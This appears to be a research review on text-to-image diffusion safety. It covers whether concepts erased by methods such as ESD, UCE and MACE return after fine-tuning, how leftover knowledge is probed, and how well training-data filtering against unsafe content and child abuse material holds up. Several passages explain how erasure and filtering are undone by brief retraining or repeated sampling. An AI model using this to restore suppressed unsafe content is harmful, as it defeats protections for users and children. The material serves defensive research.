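Other teams that counted body parts with NudeNet found a larger benefit from filtering. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) reports 751 detections on I2P for version 1.4, 515 for the filtered version 2.1 (31 percent fewer), 123 after MACE (84 percent fewer) and 55 after ESD-u (93 percent fewer). *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports 376 for version 1.4, 197 for version 2.1 (48 percent fewer) and 221 after SPM. Lu and colleagues also used NudeNet but described the improvement from filtering as minor.

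The figures for fine-tuning vary just as much. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which used a stricter detection threshold, reports counts that imply reductions of 62 percent for ESD and 65 percent for MACE. For UCE, *ConceptPrune* (2024) gives 86 percent, while the method's own paper gives 49 percent. But whenever a team used the same detector to test version 2.1 and either ESD-u or MACE, the edited model produced less nudity than version 2.1.

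Fine-tuning also takes far less computing time. The slowest method in the benchmark, AdvUnlearn, took about 10 hours on one A100, compared with 200,000 hours for version 2. ESD-u took less than seven minutes. The times for methods that learn from pictures apparently don't include making the pictures, but doing so would add little compared with version 2's total.

These results seem to contradict a common view in research on unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data from a model. Fan and colleagues call retraining without the unwanted data the gold standard, which methods that need less compute should try to match. In a small experiment with ten kinds of object, they retrained a model without images of airplanes. When asked for an airplane, the model drew unrelated things, and it still drew the other objects well.

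Every picture in that experiment was labeled, so the researchers could remove all the airplanes. Stability AI had to rely on a classifier's scores for pictures from the web. The weak results for version 2.1 are therefore evidence against Stability AI's filter and threshold, but they don't show how well retraining would work if the filter caught nearly all the unwanted pictures.

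## Whether an erased concept comes back

If an edited model draws a meadow when prompted for "a photo of a church", it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or the word "church" may just no longer lead to them. Checking the pictures with a church detector can't distinguish these outcomes. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, point out that a model also draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a string of random letters, so a harmless picture doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. They distinguish removal, which makes the concept unlikely under the model, from avoidance, or suppression, which only steers the model away from it.

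The difference matters most for open weights, because many people who download a model train it further on pictures of their own.

### Return after ordinary fine-tuning

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether an erased concept comes back when a model is fine-tuned on pictures that don't contain it. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods: ESD, SDD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands. Like SalUn, Scissorhands first looks for the weights that matter most to the concept. They measured each edited model before and after the fine-tuning.

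The methods had to erase 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), or unsafe content (defined as hate, self-harm, violence and harassment). For the celebrities, the later training used 250 pictures of ten other famous people. For Iron Man it used other fictional characters, and for the objects, things such as trout, bees and roses. For unsafe content it used I2P prompts that had never produced an inappropriate picture. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the erased content appeared, before and after this training.

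| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
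| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The celebrity results are the best evidence that erasure only suppressed the concept. Pictures of ten other people contain no information about what Andrew Garfield looks like, so a model that generates images of him after being trained on them must have kept that information.

Some of the other results are weaker evidence of whether erased concepts return. SalUn had mostly failed to erase the objects and the unsafe content, so there was little left to return. UCE had also mostly failed to erase unsafe content, so a rise of two points from 65 percent doesn't show that its edit was durable. The Iron Man test used only five prompts. The pictures the paper calls "unrelated" were usually of the same general kind as the erased ones, such as other faces.

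ESD's results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were similar, with recognisable celebrities rising from 29 to 93 percent and unsafe content from 16 to 78 percent. The study didn't test nudity, but *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on entirely harmless data can bring a model's unsafe output close to its level before erasure. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) also found that erased concepts revive after fine-tuning on general or unrelated prompts.

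Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that, in rare cases, a fine-tuned model drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in response to "airplane". Across 2,000 prompts, no method did this more than 0.8 percent of the time on average.

### Why some edits last longer

UCE was by far the best at keeping erased concepts from returning. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no return when they fine-tuned a UCE model with LoRA, and very little when they fine-tuned every weight. They suspect this is because UCE maps the concept's name directly to a broader term and changes only cross-attention.

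The choice of layers that ESD trains also seems to affect whether a concept returns. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned edited models in ten stages, starting with the pictures closest in meaning to the erased concept. After ESD-u, golf balls returned at the first stage, with only 50 pictures, and Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth. After ESD-x, which trains only cross-attention, golf balls returned at the fourth stage and the style didn't return. The researchers think this is because ESD-u edits the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning updates. If that is right, ESD-u, which works better against nudity, may also be easier to undo by accident.

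To explain why concepts return at all, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler denoiser, a single matrix $W$ that predicts the noise as $Wz_t$ and reads no text. Suppose the erased concept occupies certain directions, and let $P_C$ be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector in those directions. Successful erasure then means $P_C W = 0$, so the model predicts no noise there. Further training lowers the average of $\lVert Wz_t - \epsilon\rVert^2$. From their definitions, the gradient in the erased directions is

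$$P_C \nabla_W L_t = -2\sqrt{1-a_t}\;P_C$$

As long as any noise is present, training on any pictures pushes the model to predict noise in the erased directions again, because random noise has a component in every direction.

The paper states its result as a lower bound instead:

$$\lVert P_C \nabla_W L_t \rVert_F \ge 2\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is meant to measure how far the directions of the fine-tuning gradients overlap with those of the concept, and the researchers conclude that with any overlap the concept will inevitably return to some extent. But they define $\gamma$ as the smallest eigenvalue of a product of projections, which is zero unless both sets of directions span the whole space. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing, although the gradient itself supports a similar conclusion. Another bound, on how far the weights move, suggests that they move furthest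 in directions where the fine-tuning pictures vary little.

The simple model still can't explain how one particular face comes back. If its training ran to convergence, $W$ would become the best denoiser for the new pictures and would contain nothing specific to the old concept. For the face to return, some of the original knowledge must remain after the edit, probably in weights that the erasure hardly changed.

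Image classifiers can also recover what they were made to forget. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget particular training examples, which lowered accuracy on those examples to around 50 percent. Fine-tuning only on the examples the classifiers were meant to keep raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100 percent. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* attributes much apparent forgetting in classifiers to a mismatch between the last layer's features and the part that assigns the labels.

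### Looking for what remains

An edit can last through ordinary fine-tuning without having removed the concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested seven edits on ten objects and three painters' styles, looking for leftover knowledge in several ways. In one test, a program searched for an input that would still produce the concept. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps in making a picture, and the edited model ran the rest. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, and the last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

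| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Finished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to erase the concept when tested on ordinary prompts. UCE, the most stable method under fine-tuning, left the most of the concept in the model. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at the concept, left almost none of it but did the most damage to unrelated concepts. RECE repeats UCE's kind of edit, and STEREO combines a search for adversarial prompts with fine-tuning. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model towards the concept, then moves the original model's weights in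 the opposite direction.

The finished pictures are weaker evidence than the inputs found by search, because the part made by the original model already contains some of the concept. The original model scored 78 percent on this test, so the gap between UCE and gradient ascent is still informative.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, asked whether pictures of an erased concept remain likely under the edited model. They covered nine erasure methods and six concepts, including nudity. For each existing picture of a concept, they looked for starting noise from which the edited model would reproduce it, then compared the likelihood of that noise with the likelihood of noise found for ordinary photographs:

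$$d = \frac{\text{distance of erased-concept pictures from normal noise}}{\text{distance of ordinary pictures from normal noise}}$$

A value near 1 means pictures of the erased concept are about as likely as any others, and a high value means erasure has made them unlikely. The researchers illustrate good erasure with a value of 43. The highest they measured was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many edits scored about the same as the unedited model. The reproduced pictures were also close to the originals, and the team found at least ten clearly different starting points for a given picture.

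These results are weaker evidence against concept erasure than they seem. The paper computes the likelihood of a noise vector from its length alone, so a vector can count as likely even if random sampling would almost never produce its pattern. The test also starts from the picture it recovers, so some of the information may come from that picture and not from the model. Rusanovsky and colleagues found that the method even partly reproduced a church picture cut into small squares and shuffled, although less accurately and from less likely noise. The results show that the edited models can still render these pictures, but give little indication of how often a user would see one.

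Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, took the most direct approach and trained edited models towards the erased concept. They used two kinds of training, one based on reversing ESD's objective and one on a common technique for personalising a model. A classifier recognised the ten test objects in this share of pictures, on average:

| Edit | Original model | After erasure | Reversed objective | Personalisation |
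|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Five painters' styles also came back. With the reversed objective, the images' average similarity to the style descriptions returned to roughly the original level after both edits.

Liu and Zhang's experiment can't quite establish their conclusion that ESD and UCE leave the concept dormant in the model, because both kinds of training target the concept and they didn't compare the results with a model that had never learned it. Such a model might also learn golf balls quickly, which experiments with filtered training data can test. The return of celebrities after training on other people is better evidence of dormant knowledge.

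### The claim that users can't undo the edit

ESD's claim that users can't circumvent the erasure even if they hold the weights is wrong, at least for objects, styles and faces. This is so whether the model retained the concept or learned it again. Liu and Zhang restored an erased object in less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. Ordinary fine-tuning that wasn't meant to undo the erasure restored nearly all the celebrities ESD had erased. Li, Gu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that brief training on harmful pictures largely restores unsafe output too. Two of ESD's developers, Gandikota and Bau, also co-wrote the paper that classes ESD as avoidance.

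Suppression is useful even when an erased concept can come back. Li, Gu and colleagues note that many people who get an unsafe picture never asked for one. A model that avoids nudity protects them even if it still has the knowledge. Suppression also makes misuse harder, since undoing an edit takes some training. Suriyakumar and colleagues still consider erasure a valuable tool for developers.

The reply is weaker when the weights are open. Seven minutes is a small obstacle to someone who wants the content, and further training can unintentionally remove the protection against accidents. A hobbyist who trains a "safe" model on family portraits and shares the result may unknowingly pass on a model that is no longer safe. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask, without answering, whether the original developer or the person who did the training should be responsible for the harm.

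### Defences meant to survive fine-tuning

Several teams are now trying to make erasure last. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) ties the erased concept to related harmless ones, so that a model retrained on the erased concept loses the harmless ones. This deters misuse by degrading the retrained model, but it could also harm someone who retrains the model for an innocent purpose.

ResAlign, the method of Li, Gu and colleagues, simulates later fine-tuning while it erases. It minimises

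$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{FT}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right]$$

The loss $L_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the model is bad at producing harmful pictures, and $R$ penalises changes to harmless ones. $\theta_{FT}$ stands for the weights after someone has fine-tuned the model, so the bracket measures how much harmful ability the fine-tuning restores. Tracing every step of that training would take too much memory. ResAlign approximates its result as the weights that do best on the new data while staying close to the start:

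$$\theta_{FT} \approx \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{FT}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert \theta' - \theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how far the weights may move. The training also varies the simulated datasets, learning rates and numbers of steps, so that the model learns to resist more than one kind of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moved the weights in random directions, the bracketed term would amount to a penalty on curvature, and the method would favour weights whose neighbours are also safe.

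Li, Gu and colleagues report that ResAlign stays safer than earlier methods across many kinds of fine-tuning, even when some of the data are harmful. The composition tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues suggest that this durability is possible without severely damaging ordinary pictures. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a technique called DiMUM also resists relearning better than earlier methods, with better picture quality.

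Aladawi and colleagues instead add a short extra stage after another method has done the erasing. The stage continues training, but removes part of each gradient $g$:

$$g' = g - gP$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the directions that matter most for things that look like the erased concept. With this protection, Van Gogh's style no longer returned after ESD-u, although the classifier's peak score of 28.6 percent was just below the 30 percent that counted as a return. Golf balls returned at the fourth stage instead of the first. For ESD-x, the protection made no difference to golf balls. Adding the protection takes about six minutes, compared with about two hours for Meta-Unlearning.

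The choice of similar things had a large effect. Golf balls returned at the fourth stage when the similar things were pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls, but at the second when they were other sports balls. Their return in both cases contradicts the claim by Aladawi and colleagues that their method ensures later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure. The projection applies only during the extra stage, and later users don't have to apply it. The researchers tested two concepts, neither of which was unsafe.

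A more thorough edit might leave less of the concept to recover. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) reports that models edited with methods built to resist adversarial prompts still retain the concept's visual features, and proposes editing the self-attention layers as well as the cross-attention layers. This fits the results of Xiang and colleagues, whose edits to both kinds of layer stopped attacks with and without text.

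But *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues, with a proof, that robust erasure must degrade related concepts because the model represents them and the erased concept with overlapping features. The argument covers only related concepts, so the damage that gradient ascent and STEREO did to unrelated ones may still be avoidable.

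## Two experiments that trained models from scratch on filtered data

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a poor test of filtering because its text encoder changed along with its data. A cleaner test is to train the same model several times and change only the training pictures. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues did this for several kinds of unsafe content. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), Creţu, Kireev and colleagues did it for pictures of children.

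### One model, seven training sets

Friedrich and colleagues trained PRX, a flow-matching transformer with 1.2 billion parameters. Their dataset contains 7.94 million images, all generated by other image models. LlavaGuard checked each one for nine categories of harm, including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm, and flagged 96,000 images, or 1.2 percent.

The team removed the flagged pictures from one training set. In two others, they repeated flagged pictures until these made up 5 percent of one set and 9.6 percent of the other. They also used three smaller sets to vary the size of the collection. The text encoder, settings and number of training steps stayed the same. Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts for unsafe content.

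| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures, counting repeats | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Unsafe output rose with the unsafe share of the training data, but rose little further once that share reached 5 percent. Tripling the model's size to 3.6 billion parameters hardly changed the results.

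The difference between 0 and 1.2 percent is larger than chance would explain. The team trained five models on each of these two sets, using different random seeds. The five filtered models averaged between 14.5 and 19.3 percent unsafe output, and the five unfiltered ones between 21.6 and 22.0 percent. Some of the figures behind these averages look like copying errors, because the first row is identical to the first column in both results tables, which is very unlikely with independent runs. But models retrained later showed nearly the same gap, with 15.6 percent for both filtered models and about 20 percent for both unfiltered ones.

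### Whether the share or the number matters

In a collection of fixed size, the number of unsafe pictures and their share always rise together, so smaller sets were needed to separate their effects. One set of a million pictures contains the same 96,000 unsafe pictures as the full collection, which raises their share from 1.2 to 9.6 percent. Unsafe output was 26.2 percent with this set, compared with 20.6 percent with the full collection. Another set of a million keeps the share at 1.2 percent but has only an eighth as many unsafe pictures. Its result, 21.5 percent, was not significantly different from that of the full collection. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that unsafe output depends on the share of unsafe pictures rather than their number, at least for sets above about a million pictures. The set of 100,000 did not fit this pattern, perhaps because the model went through it 256 times.

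Every model trained on 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats. Whatever the size of the collection, about 310,000 of these were unsafe when the unsafe share was 1.2 percent, and about 2.5 million when it was 9.6 percent. The share might therefore matter only because it determines how many times the model trains on unsafe pictures.

To check this, the team trained another model for twice as long on data with a 0.6 percent share, which gave it as many encounters as the 1.2 percent model. Its unsafe output stayed near 18.4 percent throughout the extra training, compared with about 20 percent for the 1.2 percent model. This supports the share as the explanation, but the result comes from a single run, and the difference is smaller than the spread among the filtered models trained with different seeds.

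The researchers also fitted a curve to the results, where $p$ is the unsafe share of the data and $q$ the unsafe output, both in percent:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

The curve gives a rough idea of how good a filter has to be. A filter that catches 90 percent of unsafe pictures would lower their share from 1.2 to 0.12 percent, and the curve predicts that unsafe output would then fall from 21.9 to 17.3 percent, most of the reduction a perfect filter would achieve. If the share started at 9.6 percent and fell to 0.96, the predicted fall would be from 26.3 to 21.2 percent, only about half of the reduction from a perfect filter. These predictions are uncertain because the curve has four adjustable numbers and the seven training sets cover only four different shares, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

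### The claim of 17-fold amplification

In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues reported that 1.2 percent unsafe training data led to 20.6 percent unsafe output, which they called a 17-fold amplification. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the first is a share of the training pictures and the second is a share of the responses to a set of prompts, nine tenths of which sought unsafe content. Calculated the same way, the amplification would be infinite for the model trained without any flagged pictures, since it still produced some unsafe output.

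A fairer comparison would use prompts that seek unsafe content about as often as the training data contain it. The model trained on 1.2 percent unsafe data gave unsafe pictures for 22.8 percent of the prompts that sought them and 0.9 percent of the harmless ones. If 1.2 percent of prompts had sought unsafe content, the overall rate would have been

$$0.012 \times 22.8 + 0.988 \times 0.9 \approx 1.2 \text{ percent}$$

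which is the same as the share in the training data.

Researchers studying gender bias had already encountered this problem. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance of occupations in its training data by 12.6 percentage points on average. But the training captions often stated a person's gender, especially when it was unusual for the job, and the test prompts never did. When the researchers counted only captions that resembled the prompts and didn't mention gender, the exaggeration fell to 4.4 points.

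On harmless prompts, all seven models in *No Safe Dose* produced about 1 percent unsafe pictures, which is roughly the judge's error rate. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that unsafe training data make no difference to ordinary users, which seems too strong. With only 5 to 15 flagged pictures per model, the test could easily miss a small effect, and the result depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used. A filter would be most likely to help ordinary users with innocent prompts that are close to unsafe subjects, such as Schramowski and colleagues' prompts about bodies in different countries, which produced much less nudity with version 2.0 than with 1.4.

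### Why the filtered model still made unsafe pictures

The most surprising result in the study is that the unsafe rate was still 16.6 percent when the training data contained no flagged pictures. This is partly because the study defines "unsafe" broadly. Violence accounted for 5.0 points of the 16.6, weapons and drugs for 2.9, nudity for 2.7 and other sexual content for 2.4. The rate also depends on the judge, and ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 percent with three other automatic judges. The model trained on the cleanest data had the lowest rate under all four.

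The "0 percent" set was not really clean, because at least two of the other three judges flagged about 80,000 of the pictures that LlavaGuard had passed, nearly as many as it had removed. The team therefore trained a model only on pictures that all four judges had passed, and 13.6 percent of its output was unsafe. The stricter filter may have caused this three-point drop, but random seeds alone produced differences of that size. Either way, most of the unsafe output remained.

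Training on synthetic pictures might have distorted the result too, since the models that made them have their own filters and tendencies. Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1.5 million real web pictures that LlavaGuard had rated safe, and unsafe output rose to 23.1 percent. The real pictures also differed in number, subject and captions, so it is unclear what caused the rise, but synthetic pictures evidently didn't cause the problem.

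In the May version, the team attributed the problem to the text encoder, which had been trained on unfiltered data. To test this, they trained the model again with two other encoders, CLIP and Safe-CLIP, the latter of which Poppi and colleagues had retrained to place unsafe captions near harmless ones.

| Text encoder | Unsafe output, 0% unsafe data | Unsafe output, 1.2% unsafe data |
|---|---|---|
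| T5-Gemma (used in the main tests) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Filtering helped by about the same amount with every encoder, so a developer gains from both filtering the data and using Safe-CLIP. Together they reduced unsafe output from 20.6 to 9.6 percent. The researchers credit Safe-CLIP with lowering the floor by 42 percent, but that figure compares it with T5-Gemma, a different kind of encoder. Compared with ordinary CLIP, the reduction is about a third. Image quality was nearly the same with CLIP and Safe-CLIP.

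If the weights are open, a user could still replace Safe-CLIP with ordinary CLIP. It is unclear how much unsafe output would return, because this denoiser was trained on Safe-CLIP's vectors.

By November the researchers no longer thought the encoder explained the floor. They had found the direction in the prompt vectors that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones and removed it during generation, but unsafe output did not fall (it was 15.6 percent before and 16.8 percent after). They now suspect the denoiser assembles unsafe scenes from harmless parts. A model that has learned knives, people and red liquids separately may be able to draw a stabbing. This is plausible, but the test rules out only one simple way the encoder could contribute, and the result with Safe-CLIP shows that the encoder does matter.

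### Nudity, picture quality and later training

Filtering worked better on nudity than on most other categories. Pictures flagged for nudity fell from 4.5 percent of the output with the unfiltered data to 2.7 percent with the filtered data, a 40 percent reduction. This reduction is within the range that earlier tests found for Stability AI's filtered models, and most of the weight edits that Chen and colleagues tested removed more. The prompts and detectors differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that filtering works much better in a controlled experiment than it did in Stability AI's models.

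A small amount of nudity in the training data also had nearly the same effect as a much larger amount. Nude pictures made up about 28 percent of the flagged pictures, or a third of a percent of the unfiltered collection. Raising the overall share of unsafe pictures from 1.2 to 9.6 percent increased nudity in the output only from 4.5 to 5.1 percent. Weapons and drugs were the largest category of flagged pictures, at 37.5 percent, but their share of the output rose by 0.8 points over the whole range. A developer with limited resources should therefore filter the categories that most affect the output, even if others are more common in the data.

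Friedrich and colleagues found no loss of quality from filtering. The FID was 28.1 with filtering and 27.9 without, a difference well within the variation that Dufour and colleagues found between random seeds, and the CLIP scores were almost identical. This is good evidence that removing about 1 percent of a collection does little general harm. It is weaker evidence that the same holds for a strict filter that removes many harmless pictures of people.

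Filtering also added computing time. Labelling the collection took about 370 GPU hours, while training one model took about 120. At the same rate, labelling the 2.3 billion English-captioned pictures in LAION-5B would take more than 100,000 GPU hours, over half the time Stability AI reported for training version 2. LAION's own classifier, which works from CLIP's vectors, needs much less computing time.

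Later fine-tuning removed much of the benefit of filtering. The team fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four judges considered safe. Unsafe output rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent for the filtered model and from 20.6 to 26.6 percent for the model trained on the unfiltered collection, so the advantage of filtering shrank from 4.0 percentage points to 1.3. The paper stresses a more favourable comparison, with the model trained on data that was 9.6 percent unsafe, where the advantage shrank only from 9.8 to 6.9 points.

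The pattern resembles the return of erased concepts after harmless fine-tuning, but the cause may be different. Unsafe output rose in all seven models, including those trained on unfiltered data. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the extra training made pictures more realistic, which made unsafe content easier to recognise.

### Why removing known abuse images is not enough

The possibility that models combine harmless concepts matters most for child sexual abuse material. Developers can delete training images that match lists of known abuse images, but a model may still be able to combine two concepts it has only seen separately.

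*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) demonstrates this with simple synthetic pictures. A diffusion model learned separate concepts and then produced combinations absent from its training data. Its ability to combine concepts depended on the product of its abilities on the separate concepts. If a model draws each of two features correctly half the time, it would get both right about a quarter of the time. At 90 percent for each, it would get both right 81 percent of the time. The ability to combine features can therefore seem to appear suddenly, after the model has gradually improved at both.

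A developer who wants to prevent the combination therefore has to remove children, sexual content or both from the training data. Emad Mostaque gave the same reason for the filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0, which removed sexual pictures. For collections that contain adult sexual content, Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children instead. OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested removing children, partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

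Testing the filter directly would be illegal, so the experiment used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. If a model trained without images of children can't draw a child with glasses, the filter has probably prevented other combinations too. If the model can draw one, the filter has failed at a similar but easier task.

### How many pictures the filter missed

Creţu and colleagues compared more than twenty automatic methods for finding children in captioned pictures. The best method found 93.9 percent of them in one collection and 92.4 percent in another. Methods that used only the captions found 59 and 68 percent, and methods that used only the pictures found 88 and 86 percent.

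The most thorough detector also flagged 35 percent of pictures without a child. On CC3M, a collection of 2.3 million captioned web pictures, it discarded 27 percent of the pictures, although only about 7 percent show children. Roughly three quarters of the discarded pictures were false alarms. It still missed about 9,800 pictures of children. On LAION-Face, a collection of 34 million pictures with human faces, the best detector was too slow and expensive to use, so the team used one that found 87 percent of the pictures of children and missed about 519,000.

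These numbers are large compared with what a model needs to learn some narrower concepts. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that text-to-image models begin to imitate a particular face or art style after 200 to 600 training pictures. A detector would have to find more than 99.6 percent of the pictures of children in CC3M to leave fewer than 600. The threshold for a concept as broad as "child" could be quite different, but *No Safe Dose* also suggests that a model can learn a lot from a small remainder.

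Labelling LAION-Face took nine days on eight A100 GPUs. That is about 50 GPU-hours per million images, close to the 47 that Friedrich and colleagues needed, so the large amount of compute used for labelling probably isn't specific to either team.

### How much harder the filter made it

The team trained Stable Diffusion's version 1 denoiser from scratch on each collection, once with the filter and once without. They kept the starting weights, the order of the data and the random noise the same as far as possible. As in version 2.0, the text encoder was pretrained, so its training data still influenced the model. People then judged whether the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

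A lower success rate protects against misuse only if users can't simply try again. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

Suppose a model spells the name on a shop sign correctly in one picture out of ten. A user then has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one correct sign in 10 attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 29. If a change to the model halves the success rate to 5 percent, the user needs 59 attempts for the same 95 percent chance; if it cuts the rate to one in a thousand, the user needs about 3,000. In general, a success rate of $r$ requires about $3/r$ attempts, so even a large percentage reduction in the rate may add only a few minutes of work.

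The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but this can be false when the same prompt is repeated. When Friedrich and colleagues ran each of 256 prompts sixteen times on their filtered model, 57 percent of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture and 2 percent produced one every time.

Filtering clearly lowered the success rate for the substitute, a child wearing glasses, but not by enough. The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts for a 95 percent chance of generating one. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that filtering added up to about 10 attempts. The count may slightly exaggerate the failure, since it includes pictures in which the judges were only slightly confident of seeing a child with glasses. It also doesn't account for the children's apparent age, which was at least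 six years higher on average in the filtered models' pictures.

The model trained on LAION-Face needed fewer attempts than the one trained on CC3M. Creţu and colleagues take this as evidence that filtering will work even less well on larger collections, where the filter misses more pictures of children. But LAION-Face also had a higher share of these pictures after filtering, about 2 percent compared with 0.6 percent for CC3M. If Friedrich and colleagues are right that the share matters more than the number, filtering wouldn't necessarily work less well on a larger collection.

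### Open weights and a perfect filter

Creţu and colleagues state what a successful defence would require in terms of time:

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q \ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time needed to alter the model, $t_2$ the time to make and check one picture, $Q$ the number of attempts, and $t_{\max}$ a very long period such as twenty years. If the developer hosts the model and doesn't let users alter it, $t_1$ is zero and the defence works only if $Q$ is enormous. If the weights are open, altering the model would have to take about as much effort as training it from scratch for the defence to work.

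Neither filtered model came close to this standard. After further training, they needed about as many attempts as the unfiltered models, at most one more. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. The conclusion about open models applies only to people who alter the weights. Someone who downloads the filtered model and uses it unchanged faces the same limited obstacle as the user of a hosted model.

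A better detector wouldn't solve this problem. To imitate a perfect filter, the team used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. The original model couldn't draw the character. After further training on pictures of it, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures, apparently by combining two concepts it had learned separately.

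This result also weakens Liu and Zhang's conclusion that erased objects stay dormant in a model. The model quickly learned something that was absent from its original training data, so quick relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. For someone who wants to add content to an open model, it may make little difference whether the developer erased the concept or never taught it.

Glasses are an imperfect substitute for abuse material because they change a picture much less, and nearly all the test pictures show faces and clothed people. The results with glasses therefore don't establish how easily a filtered model would produce abuse material. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, lists this among fifteen open problems. Researchers may not generate such images to test a model, so nobody knows how to show that partial cleaning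 of the data is good enough.

### Damage to mothers and playgrounds

Filtering out pictures of children also removes whatever else those pictures show. Creţu and colleagues asked each model for a "woman", a "mother" and a "playground". On LAION-Face, the model trained on the filtered data produced recognisable playgrounds less often. That collection contains only pictures with faces, and the faces in playgrounds are mostly children's, so filtering probably left few playgrounds. Filtering did not have this effect on CC3M, which has many pictures without people.

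With both collections, mothers looked older after filtering. According to Koltermann, the unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies, and the babies disappeared after filtering. On LAION-Face, pictures of women and mothers also looked more like paintings and less like photographs. Creţu and colleagues also noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they didn't measure this.

An overall quality score, which compares large sets of generated and real pictures much as FID does, showed almost none of this damage. It changed significantly in only two cases. *No Safe Dose* filtered out far fewer pictures and found no loss of quality, but its general scores could have missed the same kind of damage.

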